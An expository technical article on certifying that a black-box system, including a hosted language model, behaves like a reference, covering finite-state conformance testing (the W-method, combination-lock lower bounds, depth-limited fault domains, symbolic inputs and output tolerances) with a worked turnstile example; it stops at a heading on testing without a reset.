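# Certifying that a black-box AI system behaves like a reference, using finitely many tests

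## The task and what a certificate claims

Black-box equivalence testing means trying to determine, from inputs and outputs alone, whether one system behaves like another. The tester knows one system, the reference, and takes its behaviour as correct. The tester can feed inputs to the other, the system under test, and read its outputs, but cannot see its code, weights or internal state. A test is an input, or a sequence of inputs, together with the reference's answer. The system passes a test if its answer matches the reference's. A test suite is a finite set of tests.

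A customer who pays for access to a named language model receives only text, so the provider could save money by running a cheaper model instead. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the weights Meta had published. A provider can also send only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model, and *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single response then reveals the substitution.

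Sometimes the tester owns both systems. Engineers compress a language model, for instance by storing its weights in fewer bits, and want to replace the original with the smaller copy. They may care only about benchmark accuracy, but some uses require the copy to give the same outputs as the original. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) gives two examples: systems that reuse stored answers, and regression tests that compare one version of a model with the next.

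In other work the reference is an algorithm. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to add and multiply by the schoolbook method, using recorded executions on short numbers. A network succeeds here only if it gives the right answer on every input, and inputs can be arbitrarily long.

### A turnstile, and what the tester can do

The exact theory of this kind of testing grew up around a much simpler object. A finite-state machine has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and two rules. One rule takes the current state and the current input and gives the output; the other takes the same pair and gives the next state. With both rules deterministic, as they are here, the usual name is Mealy machine. Vaandrager and Melse (2025), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, illustrate it with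 a turnstile that has two states and two inputs, coin and push:

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked (start) | coin | N (no response) | unlocked |
| locked | push | L (bar is locked) | locked |
| unlocked | coin | N (no response) | unlocked |
| unlocked | push | F (bar is free) | locked |

From the start state, the input sequence coin, push, push produces the outputs N, F, L. The two pushes produce different outputs because the first one changes the state, so a test of a system with memory has to be a sequence of inputs. Two machines are equivalent if they produce the same output sequence for every input sequence, of any length.

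The tester must be able to choose the inputs, return the system to its start state before each test, and get the same answer when repeating a test. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*, experiments with more than one input sequence usually presuppose either a reset or several copies of the machine. Without a reset, a test that follows a single coin would begin with the turnstile unlocked, and the tester would be comparing its answers with those of a reference that started locked. Opening a new conversation resets a language model, provided that the service carries nothing over from the old one.

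Repeatability is the less safe assumption for neural networks. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports earlier work on two decision models in which changing the software engine, restarting, or grouping requests differently was enough to produce "flips", answers that change although overall accuracy does not. Answers can also differ between providers. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared 15 pairs of providers serving the same model and could distinguish the two providers in 14 pairs, because of differences in numerical precision and low-level arithmetic routines. A tester who wants to make a claim about single answers must hold such conditions fixed. Otherwise the claim has to be about the distribution of answers.

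### Why passed tests prove nothing by themselves

Suppose the longest test in a suite has N inputs. A turnstile with a counter could follow the table above for the first N inputs after a reset, then answer every push with F. It would pass the whole suite but let everyone through without paying from input N + 1 onwards. Vaandrager and Melse give the general argument that, for any suite, some machine matches the reference up to the end of the longest test and differs from it afterwards.

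Longer tests only raise N. Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not help either. As long as every answer matches, the tester sees exactly what the reference would have shown, and so picks the same tests as they would for the reference. That series of tests is finite, so the counter can be set to outlast it. However, the fault requires memory. With N = 100, the faulty turnstile can be built with 200 states, since it must track both how many inputs have arrived and whether the bar is locked. This need for extra states is why a bound on their number is a useful assumption.

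Papazov and colleagues constructed a fault similar to the counting turnstile's for binary addition. Their faulty controller reproduces every step of the correct procedure on all numbers of up to three digits, then stops too early on longer ones. A tester who tried every sum of numbers up to three digits could not tell it from the correct controller. The faulty controller has 14 states and the correct one has 11. They wrote the faulty one by hand, and most of their trained networks that were large enough to contain such a rule did not learn it.

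The reset raises a version of the same difficulty, because a system that keeps a count across resets could pass an entire suite and change the next day. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Real Money, Fake Models* when they audited unofficial resellers of language models, because an endpoint that passed their checks in one period might be running another model in the next.

A system without memory escapes the counter but not the problem. Let the reference compute a function f, and take any input x that the suite leaves out. Some function g equals f everywhere except at x. It passes every test and is not f. AlBlwi, Marsit and colleagues (2024), in *Subsumption, Correctness and Relative Correctness*, call the inputs on which two programs give different outcomes their differentiator set. In those terms, a suite exposes a wrong system exactly when it contains at least one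 member of the differentiator set, and nothing in the passed tests tells the tester where that set lies or how small it is. (It also matters what counts as an outcome. If one program crashes where the other returns a number, the tester has to have decided beforehand whether a crash is an answer.)

The only way to avoid this problem is to test every input. A device with eight switches needs 256 tests. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers needs 2<sup>128</sup>, which would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years at a billion tests a second. Language models have far more possible inputs. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, or pieces of text, so there are more than 10<sup>102</sup> possible prompts of just twenty tokens.

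### Assumption, tests, conclusion

Both arguments assume that the tester has no grounds for excluding a system that passes every test but differs from the reference elsewhere. If the tester can justifiably exclude such systems, a finite test suite can prove that a system matches the reference. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state that if a program is "not pathological" and agrees with the desired function on a finite set of data, then it computes that function. This conclusion depends on what "not pathological" means.

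Budd and Angluin made this more precise in 1982 with two notions of a good test set, which Bergadano and Gunetti restate as definitions in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*. A test set is *reliable* for a program P, relative to a correct program, if agreement on the test set implies that the two programs are equivalent. This definition is of little use to a tester who does not yet know whether P is correct, because every test set, including the empty one, is reliable for a correct P, while a test set is reliable for an incorrect P only if it contains an input on which P fails.

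The other notion is adequacy. A test set is *adequate* for P if it is reliable relative to every program in a set of alternatives, meaning that it separates P from each alternative that is not equivalent to it. In Budd and Angluin's setting, P is the program under test and one of the alternatives is correct. When the tester has a reference, P is instead the reference, and the alternatives are all the systems that the black box might be. In the theory of finite-state machines, this set is called the fault domain, and a test suite is complete for it if every machine in the domain that passes is equivalent to the reference.

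The general formula comes from Bernot, in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, who wrote that hypotheses plus the success of the tests should amount to correctness, and complained that testers usually leave the hypotheses unstated. For a comparison with a reference, a certificate has the form

assumption about the system or the tests + passed tests ⇒ conclusion about behaviour.

The turnstile gives a small example. Assume the box contains either the correct turnstile or one with a single known fault: the bar never unlocks, a second coin locks it again, or it stays unlocked after somebody has gone through. The correct machine responds to coin, coin, push, push with N, N, F, L. The first two faulty machines respond to the first push with L, and the third responds to the second push with F. Under this assumption, passing this one four-input test certifies exact equivalence. Without the assumption,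 the test does not certify equivalence, because a counting turnstile with N = 4 also passes it.

Bernot points out that stronger assumptions allow smaller test suites. A tester who assumes that the system is correct needs no tests, while one who assumes almost nothing has to try every input. Useful certificates lie somewhere between, and it is hard to find an assumption that is weak enough to believe but strong enough to leave a practical number of tests.

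The statement "If the assumption holds and the tests pass, then the systems are equivalent" remains valid for a box that violates the assumption, but the tester can no longer use it to conclude anything about that box. If a wrong system passes a complete suite, the assumption must be false, but a tester who sees only the passes cannot tell. A million tests that rely on an unexamined assumption may therefore be worth less than four inputs to a turnstile whose maker can list the possible faults, so the number of passed tests is a poor guide to a certificate's worth.

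The comparison can also go wrong. Testing theorists call whatever decides whether an output is correct an oracle, and *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) lists a reference implementation as one way to get one. Its example of a bad oracle expects 1⅓ and rejects a program that returns 1.3334, although the application does not need the extra precision. The tester has to set such tolerances before the first test. And since the reference is correct only by stipulation, a certificate of equivalence also claims that the system reproduces the reference's mistakes.

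### Three things "alike" can mean

A certificate can claim exact equivalence, meaning that the two systems give the same output on every possible input or input sequence. A weaker claim is that the disagreement rate is low, meaning that on an input drawn from a stated distribution, the systems answer differently with probability at most ε. For systems whose answers vary from run to run, a certificate can also claim distributional equivalence, meaning that for each prompt, both systems give every possible answer with the same probability.

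An invented example shows how these differ. The reference is a language model that takes 1,000 yes-or-no questions, all equally likely to come up. For each question, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. An operator can run it by always printing the more probable answer (greedy decoding) or by drawing an answer at random with those probabilities.

A copy that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 is exactly equivalent to the reference under greedy decoding, because both systems print "yes" to everything. But a user who samples answers gets "no" from the reference four times in ten and from the copy one time in ten, so the two are not distributionally equivalent. Gao and colleagues criticise audits based on greedy decoding because such audits check only the most probable outputs, while many users sample.

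Suppose a copy matches the reference on 999 of 1,000 questions and swaps the two probabilities on the last one. The copy is not exactly equivalent to the reference, and under greedy decoding its disagreement rate is 0.001 when all questions are equally likely. For a customer who asks only the last question, the rate is 1. A disagreement rate is therefore meaningful only if the tester states which distribution of questions it refers to.

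Finally, a perfect duplicate of the reference is distributionally equivalent to it by construction. But when both draw their answers at random, one answers "yes" and the other "no" on any given question with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so a tester who compared single answers would reject the duplicate almost at once.

The copy that says "yes" nine times in ten has shifted probabilities, but its answers under greedy decoding are unchanged. In real compressed models, shifted probabilities and changed answers usually occur together. Almeida Felicio measured 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, recording how often the most probable next token changed and how far the probabilities moved (the total variation, or half the sum of the absolute differences). The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05. This relationship holds on average over many tokens, so a tester who needs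 every answer to match cannot use it to rule out a change on a particular prompt.

Researchers have missed the difference between a low disagreement rate and exact equivalence before. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, reported that the Neural GPU, a network for learning arithmetic, could learn a multiplication method that generalised perfectly as far as they could test. A year later Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that their trained models got more than 99% of random inputs right at lengths far beyond the training data, but typically failed when a digit had to be carried for more than about 20 steps. On random binary numbers a carry of k steps has probability 2<sup>−k</sup>, or about one in a million for k = 20. Random testing therefore had no realistic chance of finding the fault, though adding 1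 to a long string of ones would have revealed it on the first try. A certificate of a low disagreement rate on random numbers would have been true despite the fault.

The trained adder and a compressed copy that has to reproduce stored answers both need exact equivalence, while a customer who samples from a hosted model needs its output distribution to match the reference's. The weaker claims also require different assumptions. To certify a disagreement rate, the tester doesn't need to know anything about the system's internals, but must draw the test inputs independently from the stated distribution and accept some probability δ of certifying a system that should have been rejected. The distributional claim, as Gao and colleagues test it, covers only prompts from the tester's chosen distribution, so a provider could serve a different model on all other prompts.

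## How many tests suffice when the number of states is limited

The counting turnstile needs extra states to delay its fault, so a limit on the number of states also limits how late a fault can first appear. Suppose the reference has n states and the system under test has at most m. The fault domain is then the set of all deterministic finite-state machines with at most m states and the same inputs as the reference. A finite test suite can be complete for this domain.

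The tester can assume that the reference is minimal, meaning that no two of its states are equivalent, because merging equivalent states doesn't change its observable behavior. A minimal machine with n states has no equivalent with fewer, so a tester who knows that m is below n can reject the system without running any tests. Otherwise, the number of extra states, k = m − n, is zero or more, and it largely determines how much testing is needed.

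### How long a test has to be

If two machines with n and m states are not equivalent, some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs makes them give different outputs.

To prove this, we pool the states of both machines and sort them into groups, round by round. Before the first round, all n + m states form one group. After round r, two states share a group if they give the same outputs on every sequence of r inputs. A round can split groups but never join them, because states that differ within r inputs also differ within r + 1.

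Two states stay together in round r + 1 exactly when, for each input, they give the same output and lead to states that were together after round r. The outputs and next states are fixed, so the result of each round depends only on the grouping from the round before. If one round splits no group, no later round does either. States that are still together at that point give the same outputs on input sequences of any length, so they are equivalent.

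Every round before the splitting stops adds at least one group. The pool begins with one group and can have at most n + m, so at most n + m − 1 rounds split anything. If the two start states are not equivalent, one of those rounds separates them, and the number of that round is the length of a sequence that tells the two machines apart.

In a faulty version of the turnstile, a second coin locks the bar again. The pool holds four states, a locked and an unlocked one from each machine. Round 1 separates locked from unlocked states, because a push gives L (bar locked) from a locked state and F (bar free) from an unlocked one. Round 2 separates the two unlocked states, because a push after a further coin gives F in the correct machine and L in the faulty one. The two locked start states separate only in round 3, on the sequence coin, coin, push. That is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 inputs, so the bound cannot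 be lower in this case. The same holds for larger m. A turnstile that relocks at the m-th coin in a row has m states, and the shortest sequence that exposes it is m coins and a push, or m + 1 inputs.

The bound gives a complete suite consisting of every sequence of exactly n + m − 1 inputs, each applied after a reset. Shorter sequences need no separate tests because each is the beginning of a longer one. The suite has |I|<sup>n+m−1</sup> tests, where |I| is the number of possible inputs. For a turnstile with m = 2, the suite has eight tests of three inputs each, and a system that passes them all matches the reference on input sequences of every length.

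### The W-method

The exhaustive suite makes no use of what the tester knows about the reference. For a reference with ten states and ten inputs, it contains 10<sup>19</sup> tests even when k = 0. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, showed that far fewer will do. The resulting procedure goes by the name of W-method, and it builds each test from three parts:

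1. An access sequence, which takes the reference from its start state to a chosen state. The tester picks one for each of the n states. For the start state it is the empty sequence.
2. A middle, which is any sequence of at most k + 1 inputs, including the empty one. Its first input tries out a transition of the reference, and the remaining k look for extra states.
3. A separating sequence, from a set called W. For any two states of the reference, at least one sequence in W produces different outputs.

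The suite contains every test formed by joining an access sequence from A, a middle from I<sup>≤k+1</sup> and a distinguishing sequence from W, in that order. Vaandrager and Melse write this as A · I<sup>≤k+1</sup> · W. The tester can find W by running the rounds of the previous proof on the reference alone and recording, each time two states are separated, a sequence that separates them.

The tests include separating sequences because the tester cannot see which state the system has reached. A test that stops after a transition checks only that transition's output, not the state it leads to. Soucha (2019), in *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines*, shows what this can miss, using the turnstile that relocks on the second coin. The tests "push", "coin, coin" and "coin, push" exercise every transition of the reference, and the faulty turnstile passes all three. The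 second coin takes it to the wrong state, but a coin produces no response in either state, and no test pushes the bar after the second coin. Chow makes the general point that a suite which visits every transition once finds all wrong outputs but can miss wrong next states.

In Chow's own setting, the known machine was the one being tested. It was an n-state software design that might contain mistakes, and the correct version, which nobody had written down, had at most m states. Engineers were to work out the design's responses to each test and compare them with an informal specification. Because equivalence is symmetric, the theorem applies equally when the known machine is the trusted one.

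### Why passing is enough

Suppose a system with at most m = n + k states has passed the whole suite. We can assume that no two of its states are equivalent, because merging equivalent states would give a smaller system with the same behaviour.

From the states it reached after the n access sequences, the system answered the sequences in W as the reference does from its own n states. The reference's answers differ between any two of those states, so the n states the system reached must all be different. Grouping the system's states by their answers to W therefore gives at least n groups.

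The tester next places one arbitrary input in front of the sequences in W, then two, and so on up to k. The argument about rounds applies again. As long as some group holds two different states, allowing one more input in front splits at least one group, because if it split none, the states still sharing a group would be equivalent. After k steps there are n + k = m groups, unless every state already had its own group. Either way, the sequences made up of at most k arbitrary inputs followed by a member of W distinguish all of the system's states. Chow calls this set Z. Only this step of the proof uses the limit on the number of states. If the system had one more state than the tester allowed for, two different states could still share a group.

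We still need to check the transitions. Each transition of the reference goes from some state s to some state t on an input i. The suite reaches t by two routes, the access sequence for s followed by i and the access sequence for t. After each route, the suite applies every sequence in Z. Since the system passed, it responds to these sequences after both routes as the reference does from t. Because Z distinguishes all of the system's states, both routes must lead the system to the same state. The system also gave the correct output on i.

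Each state of the reference thus has a counterpart in the system, and each transition between reference states has a matching transition between their counterparts, with the same output. After a reset, the system therefore gives the same outputs as the reference on any input sequence, however long.

### The size of the suite

Lee and Yannakakis note in *Conformance Testing* that W never needs more than n − 1 sequences of at most n − 1 inputs each. An access sequence also needs at most n − 1 inputs. Multiplying the number of choices for each of the three parts of a test gives fewer than 2n<sup>2</sup>|I|<sup>k+1</sup> tests when there are at least two inputs, and none is longer than 2n + k − 1. The exponent in the W-method's bound is only k + 1, whereas the exhaustive suite's exponent is n + m − 1 = 2n + k − 1, which grows with n.

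When k = 0, the total number of inputs applied grows at most in proportion to |I|n<sup>3</sup>. Lee and Yannakakis credit Vasilevskii with showing that, for some references, every complete suite needs that many inputs, up to a constant factor.

Chow tried the method by hand on three designs, assuming each time that the correct version had as many states as the design. The last column gives the size of the exhaustive suite under the same assumption, calculated from the formula above.

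| Design | States | Inputs | W-method tests | Exhaustive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics command language | 7 | 18 | about 400 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Process-control module | 5 | 4 | 48 | 262,144 |
| Telephone-switching module | 11 | 5 | 135 | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

The tests averaged three or four inputs in length. In the graphics language, Chow found four wrong next states and four wrong outputs. A suite that visited every transition would also have exposed them, because each wrong next state came with a wrong output. The process-control module contained an error that such a suite could miss. Chow had checked only a small part of the telephone tests and had found no errors.

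*Test selection based on finite state models* (Fujiwara, Bochmann and colleagues, 1991) presents the partial W-method, which gives the same guarantee with fewer tests. It needs fewer because the tester can confirm that a transition has reached state t using only the separating sequences that distinguish t from the other states.

### The turnstile by hand

Here c stands for coin and p for push. The access sequences are the empty sequence for the locked state and c for the unlocked one. A single push separates the two states, so W = {p}.

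For k = 0, the middles are the empty sequence, c and p. The six combinations are p, cp, pp, cp again, ccp and cpp. A system that passes a test also passes every beginning of it, so the tester can drop p, which begins pp, and cp, which begins cpp. The three remaining tests are pp, ccp and cpp. For k = 1, the middles have up to two inputs, and the same procedure leaves six tests.

The table lists both suites and the outputs of the reference and two faulty turnstiles. One faulty turnstile relocks at the second coin. The other relocks at the third coin in a row, which requires three states. Bold marks a failed test.

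| Suite | Test | Reference | Second coin relocks | Third coin relocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | pp | L L | L L | L L |
| k = 0 | ccp | N N F | **N N L** | N N F |
| k = 0 | cpp | N F L | N F L | N F L |
| k = 1 | ppp | L L L | L L L | L L L |
| k = 1 | pcp | L N F | L N F | L N F |
| k = 1 | cccp | N N N F | N N N F | **N N N L** |
| k = 1 | ccpp | N N F L | **N N L L** | N N F L |
| k = 1 | cpcp | N F N F | N F N F | N F N F |
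| k = 1 | cppp | N F L L | N F L L | N F L L |

The test ccp, one of the three for k = 0, exposes the two-state fault. The three-state fault can pass all three tests because the certificate for k = 0 covers only machines with at most two states. At k = 1, one of the six tests exposes it. A turnstile that relocks at the fourth coin would pass all nine tests in these two suites. The same pattern holds for every k, because the suite for k extra states contains the test of k + 2 coins followed by a push, but no test with a longer run of coins.

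For general k, two kinds of test remain. The first kind is p, then k arbitrary inputs, then p, and there are 2<sup>k</sup> of these. The second is c, then k + 1 arbitrary inputs, then p, and there are 2<sup>k+1</sup> of these. The total is 3 · 2<sup>k</sup>, so ten extra states require 3,072 tests and twenty require 3,145,728.

Cleverer constructions need slightly fewer inputs. Vaandrager and Melse quote a five-test suite, made with the newer SPYH-method, that is complete for turnstiles with up to three states: cccp, ccpp, cppp, pcpcp and ppp. The longest test, pcpcp, replaces both pcp and cpcp, so the tester applies 20 inputs instead of 22.

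### Combination locks

Better constructions can reduce the amount of testing needed, but none can stop it from growing exponentially with k. The reason is the combination lock, a kind of machine that Edward Moore described in 1956. It has a chain of states, and in each state one input leads a step further along the chain while all the others lead off it. A tester sees unusual behavior only after entering the whole combination. Yannakakis (2006), in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, attaches such a lock to the reference and concludes that k extra states multiply the amount of testing needed by |I|<sup>k</sup>.

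For any state s of the reference and any combination of k + 1 inputs, there is a faulty system that behaves like the reference except that its last output is wrong when it receives the full combination starting in state s. The system needs k extra states to track how much of the combination it has received. An input that does not fit the combination returns it to the ordinary states. It needs no more states to track the reference's current state, because s and the inputs received so far determine it.

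One such turnstile starts in the locked state and has the combination push, coin, push, push. The bar should be locked at the last push, but it lets a second person through on one coin. This machine has five states, three of them extra.

At any moment during testing, the last k + 1 inputs form exactly one combination, and the reference was in exactly one state before those inputs. Each input the tester applies can therefore expose at most one of these faulty systems. There are n choices for the state and |I|<sup>k+1</sup> for the combination. All the resulting systems belong to the fault domain and none is equivalent to the reference, so a complete suite must expose every one of them, which takes at least n|I|<sup>k+1</sup> inputs. This bound is on inputs rather than tests because one long test can try many combinations in succession.

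For the turnstile with k = 10, the minimum is 4,096 inputs, and the W-method applies 38,912. With k = 20, the minimum is about 4.2 million, and the W-method applies about 71 million. A better method could therefore reduce the number of inputs by a factor of at most 10 in the first case and 17 in the second, but the minimum for any complete suite at least doubles with each extra state. It grows much faster for a system with more possible inputs. Vaandrager and Melse mention a model of a TCP server, the part of an operating system that handles internet connections, with 55 states and 13 possible inputs. Testing for ten extra states would require at least 55 × 13<sup>11</sup>, or about 10<sup>14</sup>, inputs, which would take some 3,000 years at a thousand inputs a second.

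The bound also applies to tests chosen at random. A tester who applies a tenth of the minimum number of inputs, however chosen, misses at least nine tenths of the locks. Most real faults probably do not resemble combination locks, but a certificate of exact equivalence has to rule out those that do, unless the tester can justify a narrower fault domain.

### What Moore, Hennie, Vasilevskii and Chow solved

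Moore's 1956 paper on thought experiments with sequential machines set out the framework. According to Lee and Yannakakis, Moore posed the problem of checking a black box against a known machine, proposed an approach and asked for a better one. Vaandrager and Melse point out that he was not looking for practical methods and knew how quickly the number of tests grows, having invented the "combination lock" machine.

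F. C. Hennie gave a partial answer in 1964 for machines without a reset, which the tester has to check with one long input sequence instead of many separate tests. Hennie's method works well if the reference has a distinguishing sequence, a single input sequence to which every state responds differently. For the turnstile, one push is enough. The length of the experiment is then polynomial in the length of the distinguishing sequence and the size of the machine. But some minimal machines have no distinguishing sequence, and for others the shortest one is exponentially long.

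Hennie found a substitute for machines without a distinguishing sequence. The tester needs to learn how the same state responds to two inputs, a and b, but applying a may move the machine to another state. Suppose that the machine has at most three states, and that the tester applies a three times and sees the output 0 each time. Counting its starting state, the machine has now passed through four states, so at least two of them are the same. Once a state repeats, further applications of a only take the machine round a loop, so its current state must be one that it was in earlier in the run. The tester therefore knows that this state would respond to a with 0, and can apply b instead. With more than two separating sequences, the tester must apply this method recursively, and the length of the test grows exponentially. Lee and Yannakakis describe a randomised construction that avoids this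 growth with high probability. In 2006, Yannakakis still listed finding a deterministic one as an open question.

Hennie also considered faults that add states. He found that the experiments then became exponentially longer, and he left it to others to make them practical when the number of states may grow appreciably.

Vasilevskii proved polynomial upper and lower bounds on the length of experiments in 1973. According to Lee and Yannakakis, his proof of the upper bound showed that the tests exist but gave no efficient algorithm for constructing them. Chow provided one for machines with a reliable reset. Vaandrager and Melse describe the two results as independent, although Chow cites Vasilevskii's paper as a source for constructing W. Both results are polynomial in the size of the reference only when k is fixed. Hennie's question about extra states remained open, and the combination locks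 rule out an efficient answer to it as long as the fault domain contains every machine with up to m states.

### Where m could come from

A complete suite's guarantee holds only if the black box has at most m states, and the theory gives no procedure for finding m. Chow says that human judgement has to supply it, usually by a guess based on the design. In all three of Chow's applications, the guess was m = n.

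Lee and Yannakakis adopt the same assumption, which is usual in the literature, that faults may change outputs and redirect transitions but do not add states. This is somewhat plausible for a circuit built from the reference's own diagram, since a wiring mistake often connects existing parts wrongly. But it can fail even there, because a design with five states needs three bits of memory, which have eight possible values. Grover, in a thesis on detecting faults in such machines, considers faults that make a design's unused states reachable. A tester who knows how much memory the circuit has can allow for these faults by setting m = 8, so k = 3.

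A device's memory limits how many states it can have, and no fault can exceed that limit as long as the hardware stays the same. Peleska (2008) remarks that hardware always imposes such a limit, but that it is too large for any practical equivalence test. Suppose the turnstile's controller has one spare byte in addition to the bit that records whether the bar is locked. It can then have up to 2 × 256 = 512 states, so k = 510, and the W-method would require 3 · 2<sup>510</sup> tests, or about 10<sup>154</sup>.

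Software usually has many such bytes. Vaandrager and Melse object that a tester with a black box normally has no sensible way to limit m to a small number, since each additional true-or-false variable in the program can double the number of states. The original design of Chow's telephone system had 23 states and seven binary variables that influenced what happened next. Treating each combination of values as a separate state could give up to 23 × 128 = 2,944 states. Chow split the design into two modules and simplified the larger one until it had only 11 states and five inputs. He could do this because he had the whole design on paper.

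A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot simplify the system in this way. The remaining options are to get m from someone who knows how the system works inside, to compute it from the memory the system uses, or to replace the limit on states with a different assumption about where faults can lie. For a neural network, computing m from memory means counting the values its stored numbers can take.

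## Test suites for weaker assumptions about faults, inputs and outputs

Because each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, even a simple mistake can make k large. Suppose the turnstile also has three language buttons, which the reference ignores. A faulty controller records, for each button, whether anybody has pressed it. It can have 2 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 16 states, so k = 14, and the W-method needs about 55 billion tests. Yet the tester can reach any of these states by inserting a coin or not, then pressing at most three buttons.

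### Limiting depth instead of the number of states

Vaandrager and Melse base their fault domain on this kind of distance. The tester fixes one access sequence for each state of the reference, and assumes that every state of the system under test can be reached by one of these sequences followed by at most r arbitrary inputs, where r is called the depth. The controller with the buttons has depth 3, for which 1,125 tests are enough.

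A small depth allows many extra states. The n states at the ends of the access sequences have n|I| outgoing transitions. Of these, n − 1 belong to the access sequences, because each sequence except the empty one extends another by one input. The other n|I| − n + 1 transitions may all lead to new states. The original turnstile has two states and two inputs, so depth 1 allows three new states, or five in total. Each further level of depth can add |I| times as many states as the level before, so depth 2 allows 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 states. The TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs could have 661 extra states at depth 1 and 9,254 at depth 2.

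The new assumption also covers the old one. Suppose a system has at most n + r states and the access sequences lead to n different ones. At most r states are left, and allowing one more input reaches at least one more of them until all are reached, so the depth is at most r. If two access sequences lead to equivalent states, the depth may be greater, but the tester will notice when a sequence that should separate the two states gets the same answer after both. Vaandrager and Melse therefore add all such systems to the fault domain, however many states they have.

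Vaandrager and Melse proved that the W-method, the partial W-method (Wp) and the HSI-method, when run for k = r, are already complete to depth r. The HSI-method gives each state its own separating sequences but makes any two states share one that separates them. The H, SPY and SPYH methods use fewer tests by relying on the limit on the number of states, and their suites can miss faults at the same depth.

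The five-test SPYH suite, for example, is complete for turnstiles with up to three states, but Vaandrager and Melse describe a five-state turnstile of depth 1 that passes all five tests and fails on coin, push, coin, push. One such machine works normally unless its first two inputs are coin and push, in which case it lets that person through and never unlocks again. The W-method's six tests for k = 1 include the sequence that exposes this fault. SPYH uses two fewer inputs than the W-method's 22, but it lacks the W-method's guarantee for turnstiles with four or five states.

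The amount of testing still grows exponentially, now in r. The new domain includes all combination locks with r extra states, so a complete suite has to apply at least n|I|<sup>r+1</sup> inputs, or about 121,000 for the TCP server at depth 2. Vaandrager and Melse present their result as a solution to Hennie's problem, and it does let the number of states increase appreciably. But it doesn't help with faults that take a long time to appear. For example, a turnstile that counts to 100 before it fails has a depth of about 100.

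The tester also still needs a basis for choosing r. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faults lie at a small depth. They mention experiments in which Hübner and colleagues planted faults in a speed monitor and an airbag controller. W and Wp suites exposed more of these faults than random tests did, even when the faulty system had more states than the suite allowed for. Vaandrager and Melse suggest checking how many of the faults detected in those experiments a limit on depth would have covered.

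### When there are too many inputs to list

The other number in the bound is |I|. A device that accepts any integer has infinitely many inputs, so even a suite for depth 0 would be infinite. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2026) avoids this problem for machines that treat large groups of inputs alike. A symbolic machine has finitely many states, but each transition carries a condition on the input and a formula for the output, such as "if x is even, output x<sup>2</sup>".

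The tester needs a finite list of conditions and a finite list of formulas that together suffice to describe the system under test, as well as a limit on its states and a reliable reset. The conditions and formulas may depend only on the current input. The tester then chooses a finite set of representative inputs that meets two requirements:

1. If some input satisfies two of the listed conditions at once, the set contains such an input.
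2. If two formulas differ anywhere in that overlap, the set contains an input from the overlap on which they differ.

In Huang and Peleska's example, the conditions are x ≤ 0, x > 0, x even, x odd, |x| < 10 and |x| ≥ 10, and the formulas are 0, x, x<sup>2</sup>, 2x and x + 1. The integers −11, −2, 7 and 14 meet both requirements and can stand for all other integers. The reference checks whether its second input is even, but one faulty system checks the input's sign instead. Given 7 and then 14, the reference outputs 14 and 14, and the faulty system outputs 14 and 15.

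The representatives are enough because every sequence of integers has a matching sequence of representatives that takes both machines through the same transitions. At each step, the reference applies one condition and formula, and the system may apply others. The matching representative satisfies both conditions, and the two formulas differ on it if they differ on any integer that satisfies both. If the machines agree on every sequence of representatives, the two formulas at each step must agree on every integer that satisfies both conditions, so the machines also agree on the original sequence. A suite that is complete for finite-state machines with these four inputs therefore certifies equivalence on all integers.

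The method depends heavily on the lists. A system that goes wrong only at x = 1,000 could pass every test, because the condition x = 1,000 is not on the list. When Huang and Peleska use their method to learn a model, they expect to get the lists from static analysis of the program's code. A tester with only a black box has no code to analyse and must get the lists from somebody who does.

### Outputs within a tolerance

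Measuring devices rarely reproduce a reference's outputs exactly, so the tester can allow a tolerance t and claim only that every output lies within t of the reference's. Hierons and Mousavi (2026) show in *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* that the usual test suites are not complete for this claim.

Their reference is a thermostat with two inputs, read and switch. A read returns 19 when the heater is off and 20 when it is on. A switch changes the heater's state and returns the new one, "on" or "off". With a tolerance of 0.5, reads can fail to distinguish the two states, because a system that returns 19.5 for every read is within tolerance of both. One such system also returns "off" for every switch after the first, so the heater never comes back on. A standard HSI suite that uses reads to separate the states misses this fault.

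Hierons and Mousavi solve the problem by separating states only with outputs that differ by more than 2t. By the triangle inequality, no single output can be within t of both. The readings 19 and 20 differ by exactly 2t, so they can't be used, but "on" and "off" can. If the tester uses a switch to separate the states, three tests suffice for k = 0. The test with three switches in a row exposes the fault.

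With this change, W, Wp and HSI suites are again complete for systems with at most m states, even though the system's outputs can take infinitely many values. Every pair of the reference's states must meet the condition. If the thermostat's states differed only in their readings, the tester would need more precise measurements and a smaller t. Separating sequences can also be up to n(n − 1)/2 inputs long instead of n − 1, and the suite still grows exponentially with k.

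Hierons and Mousavi also allow an output to be a probability distribution, which the tester estimates by repeating a test. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to non-deterministic machines and to machines whose transitions carry integer weights.

### Testing without a reset

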